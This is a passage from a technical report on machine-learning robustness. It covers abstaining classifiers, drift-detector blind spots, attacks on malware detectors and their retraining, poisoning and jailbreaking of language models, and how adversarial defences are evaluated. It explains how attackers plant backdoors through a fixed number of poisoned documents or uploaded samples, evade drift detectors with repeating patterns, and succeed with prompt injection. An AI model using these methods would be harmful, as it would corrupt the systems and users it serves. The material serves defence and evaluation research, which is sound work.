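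Thousands of nearly identical images are easy to notice, so this is a mild test. An attacker who knew about the second classifier would vary the errors more. The theory does cover such an attacker, who may know h, the training data and the algorithm, and may alter any number of test inputs. It also covers an attacker who adds correctly labelled examples to the training data.

But the theory depends on assumptions that many systems do not meet. The defender needs a large batch of test inputs before answering. A platform that must classify images immediately could still run the check once a day and review the images it should have refused. The labelling rule must also stay the same, which rules out concept shift, such as subscribers starting to regard a newsletter as spam. And some rule in the model family must be perfectly accurate. If the best rule errs on 2% of both training and test data,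 no method can guarantee that errors and refusals are both below 5%.

The limit on refusals prevents an attacker from using the defence to shut out most ordinary users. However, it applies only to the average over ordinary data, so a group that supplies less than a fraction ε of that data could have every input refused. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using refusals as a substitute for collecting representative data.

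### Refusals with a price

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give each refusal a fixed cost c, while an error costs 1. For each test input, their method chooses a probability of refusing. It picks these probabilities to minimise the worst loss under any labelling rule that fits the training data. The defender can compute this without knowing D, D′ or the true rule. The expected loss is at most

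c × TV(D′, D) + 2d log₂(3n) / n

Suppose a refusal counts a tenth as much as an error, and an attacker has shifted the test data by a total variation distance of 0.2. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.02 + 0.0036, or about 0.024. Without the shift, it is 0.0036. The method avoids the √(d/n) limit because it counts only refusals on the actual test data, whereas a PQ learner must also limit refusals on ordinary data that may not appear in the test set.

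If an attacker alters individual test inputs, the bound is nearly as low as if the defender knew which inputs were altered and refused only those. This is because refusing only those inputs is one of the method's options, and the method selects the option with the lowest worst-case loss.

Computing time is a harder problem. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, point out that earlier PQ learners relied on training steps that are computationally hard even for linear classifiers. Their algorithms are efficient for several simple families of classifiers at a fixed error level, provided the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian. Much like the filter for poisoned data, the algorithms repeatedly look for regions where nearly all the test points are outliers and refuse to predict there. Unlike that filter,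 they work even when most of the points are outliers, because the defender has clean training data for comparison.

Goel and colleagues also improve a method that either accepts or refuses a whole test set. Earlier versions could refuse the set because of a tiny shift. The new versions tolerate a shift, measured in total variation distance, of the same order as the error the defender allows. This matters because real data always shift a little.

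*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn a method that refuses whole test sets into one that refuses single inputs, by dividing the input space into regions and applying the method to each. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a newer PQ learner, which trains a classifier and then filters the test data to suit it. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends refusal to systems that imitate an expert's actions, allowing them to hand control back to the expert when conditions change.

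### What drift detectors miss

Operators usually also monitor the whole stream of inputs for changes, which engineers call concept drift whether or not the labelling rule has changed. Some detectors track the model's accuracy, which requires a steady supply of labels. Others use only the inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) note in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* that these are prone to false alarms, because they react to any change in the inputs, even changes that do not reduce the classifier's accuracy. An attacker's changes differ from these because the attacker first probes the classifier, then alters only the malicious inputs, in whatever way gets them past it.

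A typical detector that doesn't use labels compares two windows of data, such as the latest 100 messages and an earlier 100. A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed, and the detector raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a threshold.

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves that many such detectors have blind spots, however much data they receive. Suppose a detector compares the latest 100 messages with the 100 before them, and an attacker sends the first ten of every 100. Any window of 100 consecutive messages contains exactly ten from the attacker, so all the windows look alike even though the stream keeps changing. The blind spot depends on how the detector chooses its earlier window.

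| Earlier window | Changes the detector misses |
|---|---|
| Slides along next to the latest window | A pattern that repeats once per window length |
| Fixed at the start of the stream | A pattern that repeats once per window length and has the same average as the start |
| Grows as data arrive | Any changes during the initial period, if the data then stay constant at that period's average |

In simulated streams of 1,000 points, a repeating pattern kept the sliding detector's p-value above 0.27 throughout the stream in about 90% of runs, far too high to raise an alarm. A detector with a fixed earlier window of 150 points easily detected the same pattern.

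These blind spots are of limited use to an attacker because the earlier window must already contain the pattern or have the right average. An attack that begins suddenly in a clean stream changes the average and can be detected with enough data. The blind spots are more worrying for a defender whose reference data may already contain attacks.

Combining detectors helps, because a change must then escape all of them, but the choice of window lengths matters. A pattern that repeats every 50 messages escapes sliding windows of both 100 and 150 messages, whereas no repeating pattern escapes windows of both 100 and 101. Detectors that test each feature separately miss changes in correlations. If "invoice" and "urgent" each still appear in 10% of messages but start to appear together, such a test does not detect the change.

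A defender can also deliberately make a detector ignore certain changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network by monitoring pressure. With a one-day window, the detector reacted to weekends, but with a one-week window it mainly found the leak, because the weekly cycle of demand no longer affected the comparison.

### Retraining on data the attacker supplies

Malware detection shows what happens when inputs change but the model doesn't. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 for *LAMDA*. They trained detectors on apps from the first two years and tested them on later ones without retraining. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a method that combines decision trees. The F1 score combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malware that the detector flags, and a perfect score is 100.

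| Test apps from | F1 score | Malware missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97.5 | under 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Almost all of the new errors are missed malware. We would expect this if attackers were adapting, but new kinds of malware could cause the same pattern without anyone trying to fool these detectors. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied a newer collection and found that different types of evidence about an app also agree less with one another over time. There is also direct evidence of adaptation. *Trident* (2026) describes research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and revise them until no scanner flags them.

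The usual response is to label some recent apps and retrain, but people can check only a few. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates of up to 10,000 new apps a day on Google's store and a review capacity of about 80 a day at an average company. A selective classifier that refused only 1% of those apps would send reviewers up to 100 a day.

Operators therefore have to decide when to retrain and what to label. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares never retraining, retraining on a schedule and retraining only when a detector reports drift. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) describes an earlier study in which retraining after detected drift worked about as well as retraining on a schedule and required fewer models. But if retraining depends on detected drift, an attacker can delay it by evading the drift detector.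 *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) notes that existing methods for keeping malware detectors up to date do not consider adversarial robustness.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured how much retraining helps against an attacker who keeps adapting. They trained detectors on Android apps from 2021 and updated them every month, usually with correct labels for the 400 apps the detector was least certain about. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker knew each detector and added up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app. The table gives the evasion rate, the share of otherwise detected malware that got past the detector.

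| Detector | F1, no attack | Evasion, attacked apps kept out of retraining | Evasion, attacked apps included | F1, attacked apps included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 100% | 79.6% | 7.5 |
| Simple neural network | 37.5 | 100% | 55.4% | 17.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.6 | 100% | 26.0% | 32.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 0% | 38.4 |

Retraining on attacked apps greatly reduced evasion for some detectors but did not help the linear model. The test may overstate the benefit of retraining, because the attacker drew on a fixed stock of code and a real one could keep finding new material. In another version of the test, the attacker also made the detector confident enough that the app would probably not be among the 400 chosen for labelling. The evasion rate then rose from 83% to 91% against one neural network but fell to 21% against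 the reinforcement-learning detector.

MalSets, the researchers' own detector, does not depend on retraining for its protection. Its score can never fall when an attacker adds code, because it keeps only the strongest value of each internal signal and its final step lets no signal lower the score. This design reduces accuracy. A similar detector without the restriction on the final step had an F1 of 48.1 when there was no attack, but 96.5% of attacked apps evaded it when such apps were left out of retraining. The guarantee also covers only added code, so it does not apply when an attacker removes or disguises code.

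As in the industrial plant described earlier, retraining gives the attacker a way into the training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, study a defender who adds the most unusual recent samples to the training data. Some of these samples come from platforms where anyone can upload files. An attacker can therefore try to plant a backdoor by uploading harmless programs that contain a trigger. Analysts correctly label these programs harmless, and the attacker later adds the same trigger to malware.

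For the attack to succeed, the malware must get past the classifier and avoid being among the unusual samples that analysts inspect. Yang and colleagues found that changes that fool the classifier do not always fool the drift detector, so using both can make an attack harder. In their poisoning experiments, however, every sample added during retraining came from the attacker, which is an extreme case.

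Choosing unusual samples to label can greatly increase an attacker's share of the training data. Herzog and colleagues' collection contains about 4,700 apps a month. An attacker who uploads 40 of them contributes less than 1%, but if the defender selects all 40 among the 400 to label, they make up 10% of the new training data. A method for following drift seeks out the unusual samples that a filter for poisoned data would tend to remove. A defender could also label some randomly chosen apps and limit how many samples come from any one source.

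Retraining fails if malicious inputs become indistinguishable from legitimate ones in the features the model uses. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that defenders should prioritise preventing this, even if doing so makes evasion slightly easier, because they can recover from an attack that remains detectable. Once the two classes overlap completely, defenders have to find new features, which may require experts to examine samples by hand.

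## Applying the methods to language models

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a vast collection of text, mostly from the web (pretraining), and then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Attackers can reach it at the same two points as other models, by planting documents in the training data or writing inputs that make the finished model misbehave. In the image experiments, a defender could measure an attack in brightness levels, look through the training set and compare each answer with one correct label, all of which are much harder to do with a language model.

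### Which ambiguity sets still make sense

Researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. A limit on the number of changed words, for example, would allow deleting "not" from "do not open the valve", which reverses the meaning, but would forbid translating the sentence into French, which changes every word and keeps the meaning.

The goal is different too. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that an image classifier should keep its label when the input changes slightly, whereas a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. The quantity to keep small is

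probability of failure on prompt x = Σ over harmful responses y of p(y | x)

and nobody can list all the harmful responses. Suppose that 1,000 different responses to a prompt would be harmful and the model gives each with a probability of 0.01%. The total is 10%, and training that eliminates one of them reduces it only to 9.99%.

A defender can still define uncertainty sets that don't require measuring the distance between texts. For example, the defender can bound the number of training documents an attacker controls, or require good performance on every language and topic in a list. For an assistant that reads web pages, the defender can trust the user's instructions and assume that a page may contain any text. Because this set doesn't limit the page's text, the defender also has to limit what the assistant can do after reading it.

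A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, so distances can be measured inside the model. An ambiguity set can let every embedding move by up to ε in 2-norm. This set suits training because PGD works on numbers but not directly on words. But it describes a real attacker poorly, since most points in it correspond to no text, and a reworded prompt may lie far outside it. Hu and colleagues set ε to infinity in their experiments and limited only the number of attack steps, so ε does not determine which changes the model must withstand.

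### A fixed number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker needs a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to attack. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which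 may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The table shows what fraction of the training data these make up when developers use the standard 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents in a share of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
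| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The poison fraction that ordinary training tolerates shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, so a tolerance measured on a small model does not carry over to a large one. For example, a developer might find no backdoor in the smallest model at 0.001% poison, but at 13 billion parameters the same fraction allows six times as many poisoned documents as the attack needs.

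The robust estimators described earlier would not solve the problem, because their guarantees limit average error, which a backdoor with a rare trigger barely changes, and because they need far too much data. The least demanding high-dimensional method needs on the order of d/α examples, or about 8 × 10¹⁵ for a model with 13 billion parameters. The dataset has about 155 million documents, assuming ordinary documents are as long as the poisoned ones.

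Manual inspection is no more effective. Someone who reads 100,000 of those documents at random has about a 15% chance of coming across at least one of the 250, and might not recognise it.

A limit stated as a number of documents makes more sense, and a cap per source, like the earlier cap on labels per account, can provide one. If the dataset includes at most three documents from each website, an attacker who controls 30 websites can plant at most 90, however large the dataset grows. Even 100 documents may be too many to allow, because other backdoors may need fewer.

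Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made an existing model switch language. They also found it in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training, so they have not shown a complete attack on a finished assistant.

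The number of poisoned examples needed is not always constant either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of poisoning, in which 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. They also found that some poisoning survives data filtering, even when the defender knows how the attacker made the poisoned examples.

### Safety training covers less than the model can do

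Manipulated inputs to language models often look ordinary, and *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes an explanation. Pretraining covers an enormous range of languages, formats and styles, and the model gains abilities across much of that range. Safety training uses far fewer examples, of fewer kinds. A harmful request can therefore resemble the data from which the model learned to be useful but not the data from which it learned to refuse. In this report's terms, the attacker exploits a distribution shift between two stages of the model's training.

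Hu and colleagues apply this explanation to adversarial training. Most methods search for the worst change near each training prompt, but the prompts cover too little of natural language, so the model stays vulnerable to prompts far from them. They therefore used a text generator to produce many natural-sounding prompts for each kind of harmful request, and perturbed the embeddings of those prompts during training.

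The table shows their results on 100 harmful requests. An attack counts as successful if any of five methods worked. The other columns show how often the model complied on XSTest, which checks whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful.

| What the training altered | Llama-3-8B: attacked successfully | Llama-3-8B: complied on XSTest | Qwen2.5-14B: attacked successfully | Qwen2.5-14B: complied on XSTest |
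|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 66.0% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Embeddings | 88% | 46.4% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Internal activations | 94% | 44.4% | – | – |
| Text and embeddings | 77% | 45.6% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Embeddings of generated prompts | 36% | 46.4% | 18% | 46.4% |

Embedding training on Llama held four of the five attacks to success rates of 13% or less, but the fifth, which used natural-sounding prompts, succeeded 88% of the time. Raising the number of generated training prompts per kind of request from one to 16 cut that attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. Both results support the idea that coverage is the problem. However, the same method generated both the new training prompts and the hardest test prompts, so the gain against other natural-sounding attacks may be smaller.

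Hu and colleagues also prove that the model's average worst-case loss on real prompts differs from that on generated ones by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε is the average total variation distance between real and generated prompts. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.1. But nobody can measure that distance for natural language as a whole, and an attacker can search for the rare prompts that the generator misses.

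### Training on changes that no text could produce

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) explains why training on altered embeddings could help against attacks written in words. The explanation is for a much simpler model, in which inputs are vectors and a matrix turns them into embeddings. If that matrix stretches changes by at most a factor of 2, an input change of size 0.3 moves the embedding by at most 0.6. Training against every embedding change of size up to 1 therefore covers the change this input causes.

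A larger radius in embedding space provably improves the bound on error under attack. The bound is best when the matrix neither stretches nor shrinks any direction too much, which is the reason for adding a penalty that makes the stretching more even. In tests on six real models and six attacks, adding this penalty gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness than the original method. The proof covers linear regression, where small changes have a clear meaning, and not sentences.

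Other methods alter the activations in the model's middle layers. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier versions trained the model against too narrow a range of failures, because each step pushed it towards a single kind of harmful behaviour. Their method makes many changes at once and rewards large effects that differ from one another, using the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Two effects of length 1 score 2 if they are at right angles and about 1.41 if they are identical.

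The experiments tested three models against seven attacks. The harm score below is the average over the seven attacks, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Refused" is the share of harmless but borderline requests that the model refused.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: harm | Refused | Llama-3-8B: harm | Refused | Mistral-7B: harm | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.4 | 5.6% | 15.7 | 10.0% | 50.8 | 1.2% |
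| One fixed harmful target | 10.2 | 21.5% | 6.6 | 38.4% | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 8.7 | 15.4% | 6.3 | 27.4% | 10.9 | 3.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 4.1 | 12.5% | 4.2 | 19.5% | 5.3 | 4.2% |

Variety seems to matter more than quantity. In a separate test, the 64 most different changes protected the model as well as the full set of 512. The comparison with Hu and colleagues' method is incomplete because the seven attacks did not include the natural-sounding prompts that their method was built to resist. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that adding a vector to the activations explores only a limited neighbourhood around them.

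Every method in both tables made the models refuse more harmless requests. The original Llama model wrongly refused one borderline request in ten, and Chen and colleagues' version refused almost one in five. A robustness figure means little without the refusal rate, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect harm score.

Refusing more often does not in itself make a model robust. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models and finds a correlation of only −0.03 between how often they refuse harmless requests and how often they comply with harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones.

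### Results from commercial models

The largest developers now use adversarial training on their main products, particularly against prompt injection, in which an attacker's text contains instructions that the model wrongly follows. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had built a model called GPT-Red to search for such attacks and used it to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on the company's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection.

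The improvement depends on where the attack text comes from. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive in the chat. Indirect attacks, hidden in content that the model processes during a task, succeeded 3.77% of the time. The two tests used different attacks, so the ratio between these rates is not precise. The lower rate probably also overstates Sol's robustness more, because it measures resistance to GPT-Red, which OpenAI also used in training.

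A success rate of a few per cent is high if an attacker can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack on that earlier Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the model evidently resisted some attacks consistently, though it still failed in most cases when the attacker had 100 attempts.

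Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

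Some of the trade-off between safety and usefulness now occurs outside the model. Fable 5.1 has separate classifiers that block risky exchanges, and Anthropic accepts that they will also block some harmless uses. The older trade-off within the model also remains. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

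### Whether larger models tolerate more

One theory from 2026 suggests that size itself provides some protection. It concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, treat each task as a linear regression with its own vector of weights. An attacker may replace the distribution of tasks with any other within an order-2 Wasserstein distance ρ. They prove that the worst expected loss is, with high probability, at most

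ordinary loss + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

where d is the number of input features, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and m is the width of each attention head, the part of the model that relates one piece of the prompt to another. C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. A wider head shrinks the second term, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tolerable radius grows like √m.

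That growth has a limit under this bound, because the third term does not depend on m. Suppose C₁√d = 1, C₂ = 0.5 and N = 100, and the defender accepts an increase of 0.1 in the loss. Leaving out the last term, the guaranteed radius is 0.64 for m = 64 and 0.92 for m = 256, so quadrupling m increases it by less than half. No value of m can take the radius beyond 1.41 without more examples.

The proof covers a model with one layer and a simplified, linear form of attention, trained perfectly on Gaussian data. Real language models have many layers and non-linear attention, and the step that equates the model with ridge regression fails for them. Zhang and colleagues therefore present their tests on 21 real models, with up to 7 billion parameters, as a rough check. They gave wrong labels to some of the examples in the prompt and recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed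 above 70%. With eight examples, this share rose with size in one family of models, from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. But with four examples, the 3-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the 7-billion-parameter one.

Models that scored below 70% with correct labels had almost no tolerance, but the definition guarantees that result. The shares above one half are also hard to interpret. A model that followed its examples would give mostly wrong answers once most labels were wrong, so the larger models may have done well partly by ignoring the examples and relying on what they had learned in training. That helps when the examples are poisoned, but it would be a fault if the user wanted the model to learn a new rule from them.

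The theory also does not cover requests that safety training missed, or poisoned training data. Larger models had no advantage against poisoning, and their larger training sets gave an attacker more places to insert poisoned examples.

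## Testing the finished defence

Developers usually test tolerance of natural shift by running a model on shifted inputs and averaging its errors. That average is a poor measure of security. Suppose a model errs on 0.1% of shifted inputs. An attacker who can try 1,000 independent ones finds an error with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a model errs on one input in 1,000, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of finding an error in 100 tries and a 99.3% chance in 5,000. Keeping that chance to 1% over 1,000 tries requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. To be 95% confident of that rate, a tester would have to run about 300,000 inputs without an error. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme case, in which a system fails one time in a billion and a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

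Real attempts are often not independent, as with the repeated prompt injections described earlier, which lowers the attacker's chance of success. An attacker who follows the model's gradients instead of guessing has a better chance.

A fuller test has six steps:

1. Fix the ambiguity set and what the attacker knows. This settles what will count as a failure.
2. Measure accuracy on clean data and under several natural shifts, which shows what the defence costs and how it copes with changes nobody chose.
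3. Attack the model with methods designed for its defence. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy.
4. Retrain on data poisoned at several rates, and measure both the average error and the error on the attacker's targets. This tests the training procedure, not just one trained model.
5. Try larger radii and attacks that the developer did not plan for, to see how quickly protection fails outside the ambiguity set.
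6. Break the results down by subgroup and count refusals, which shows who bears the errors.

### Setting the terms

The developer of a defence must specify the attacker's goals and knowledge as well as an ambiguity set. Carlini and colleagues stress that testers must also judge the defence on these terms. If a developer claims robustness to changes of up to 1.5 in 2-norm, a successful attack using a change of size 3 is useful to know about but does not disprove the claim.

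The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the model. Fresh random noise for each input meets both conditions. A single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find the vector by comparing an output with the expected one, and then subtract it.

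The fairest comparison for the natural-shift tests is with an undefended model of the same design. Carlini and colleagues suggest three tests that are easy to run on a defence meant to be general: random rotations and translations, common corruptions, and Gaussian noise of increasing strength. The developer must not train on these changes, or the results will show only that the model has learned them.

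A model that may refuse to answer also needs to be tested for whether its confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues found an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in models trained against max-norm attacks, compared with 4 points for an ordinary model. Most of the robust models were underconfident, so a refusal threshold carried over from an ordinary model could reject many correct answers. Rescaling the confidence closed much of the gap, but not all.

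### Attacks built for the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Defences have a poor record against such attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that early adaptive attacks evaded all ten detection methods they targeted. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

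By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, but the tests were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences and reduced the accuracy of each to well below the claimed figure. Their successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

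Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated part of it. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a developer cannot make a defence look good by tuning the attack badly:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the ordinary training loss
- the same method with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
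- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

The step size starts at twice the perturbation radius. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving.

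The second loss addresses a weakness of the first, whose gradient can round to zero when a model's scores are very large. If z_y is the score of the correct class and z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores, the basic version of this loss is

−(z_y − highest score of any other class) / (z₁ − z₃)

and the attack succeeds when it becomes positive. With scores of 5, 4 and 1, and the first class correct, the loss is −0.25. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at −0.25. On one defence, the version of PGD with the ordinary loss left an accuracy of 89.48%, while the version based on this loss left 0%.

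AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another succeeds on images 21 to 50, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but the true figure is at most 50%. Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components. For all but one, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8.

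RobustBench is a public protocol for testing defences. Croce and colleagues limit perturbations to 8/255 in max-norm or 0.5 in 2-norm for CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 in max-norm for ImageNet. They run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developer's figures, and list a lower result if anyone finds a better attack. They exclude three kinds of model that tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust: those whose gradients are generally zero, those with random components, and those that solve an optimisation problem for every input.

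The software also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. A model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% led to this warning. AutoAttack reduced that accuracy to 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 percentage points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced the accuracy to 7.4%.

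AutoAttack is still a common test of robustness. Lee and Chung (2025), for example, use it in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* to evaluate small networks that learn from larger robust ones. But Croce and Hein call it a minimal test, and a defence can exploit its assumptions. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that adds a "dummy" class for every real class. Training steers altered images of a cat towards "dummy cat", and the system then converts that answer back to "cat". An attack that only tries to lower the score for "cat" tends to push the image into "dummy cat", so the final answer is still correct. When Yu and colleagues lowered both scores at once, the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.61% to 29.52%.

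The RobustBench protocol also leaves out most other ways of altering an image, as well as poisoning and refusals. Croce and colleagues state that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment.

### Signs of a false result

A high robust accuracy can mean that the model is strong or that the attack is broken. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a broken attack:

- An attack with one step works better than one with many steps.
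- An attack without gradients works better than one with them, although the second has more information.
- Robust accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may make unlimited changes.
- Random sampling within the radius finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger radius does not make the attack much more successful.

Any claim that a model does better than guessing under max-norm changes of half the brightness range must be wrong, because changes that large can turn every picture into the same plain grey. Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of attack steps. If this finds more errors, the tester stopped the original attack too early.

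A tester can use the five signs to reject a result but not to confirm one, though many researchers came to treat them as a checklist that clears any defence showing none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in a method that adds random noise inside the network. They combined it with adversarial training on 100 ImageNet classes. Under PGD at a radius of 4/255, one version scored 60.60%, compared with 50.94% for the same network without noise. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the score fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network weaker even though the method passed the checklist.

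### Retraining on poisoned data

To test a defence against poisoning, the tester retrains the model at each contamination fraction, including zero. The tester has to measure average accuracy and also how often the trigger works, or how often the attacker changes the answer on a chosen input.

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, November 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that researchers seldom do all of this. They tested 73% of the defences on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used the larger ImageNet-1K. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker. Around 5% reported how long the defence takes to run, and most did not discuss its effect on a model with no backdoor.

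The reviewers then ran over 3,000 experiments of their own on about 15 defences, with poisoning rates of 0, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The usual rates in the literature are 1% and 5%, and only about one paper in twenty uses 0.5%. The table gives some of their CIFAR-100 results, averaged over several attacks and network designs. The last four columns show how often the trigger still worked.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Trigger works, 0.5% poison | 1% | 5% | 20% |
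|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 66.8% | 73.9% | 87.9% | 98.7% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 17.4% | 23.1% |

At 0.5% poison, AIBD's model is almost useless, although it looks perfect if only the trigger is tested. BadExpert preserves accuracy but leaves the backdoor in place. PDB and NAD seem to improve as the poisoning rate rises, but this may only reflect a change in the mix of attacks. The reviewers could not run the Narcissus attack at the two highest rates because it poisons a single class without changing labels, and each class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100.

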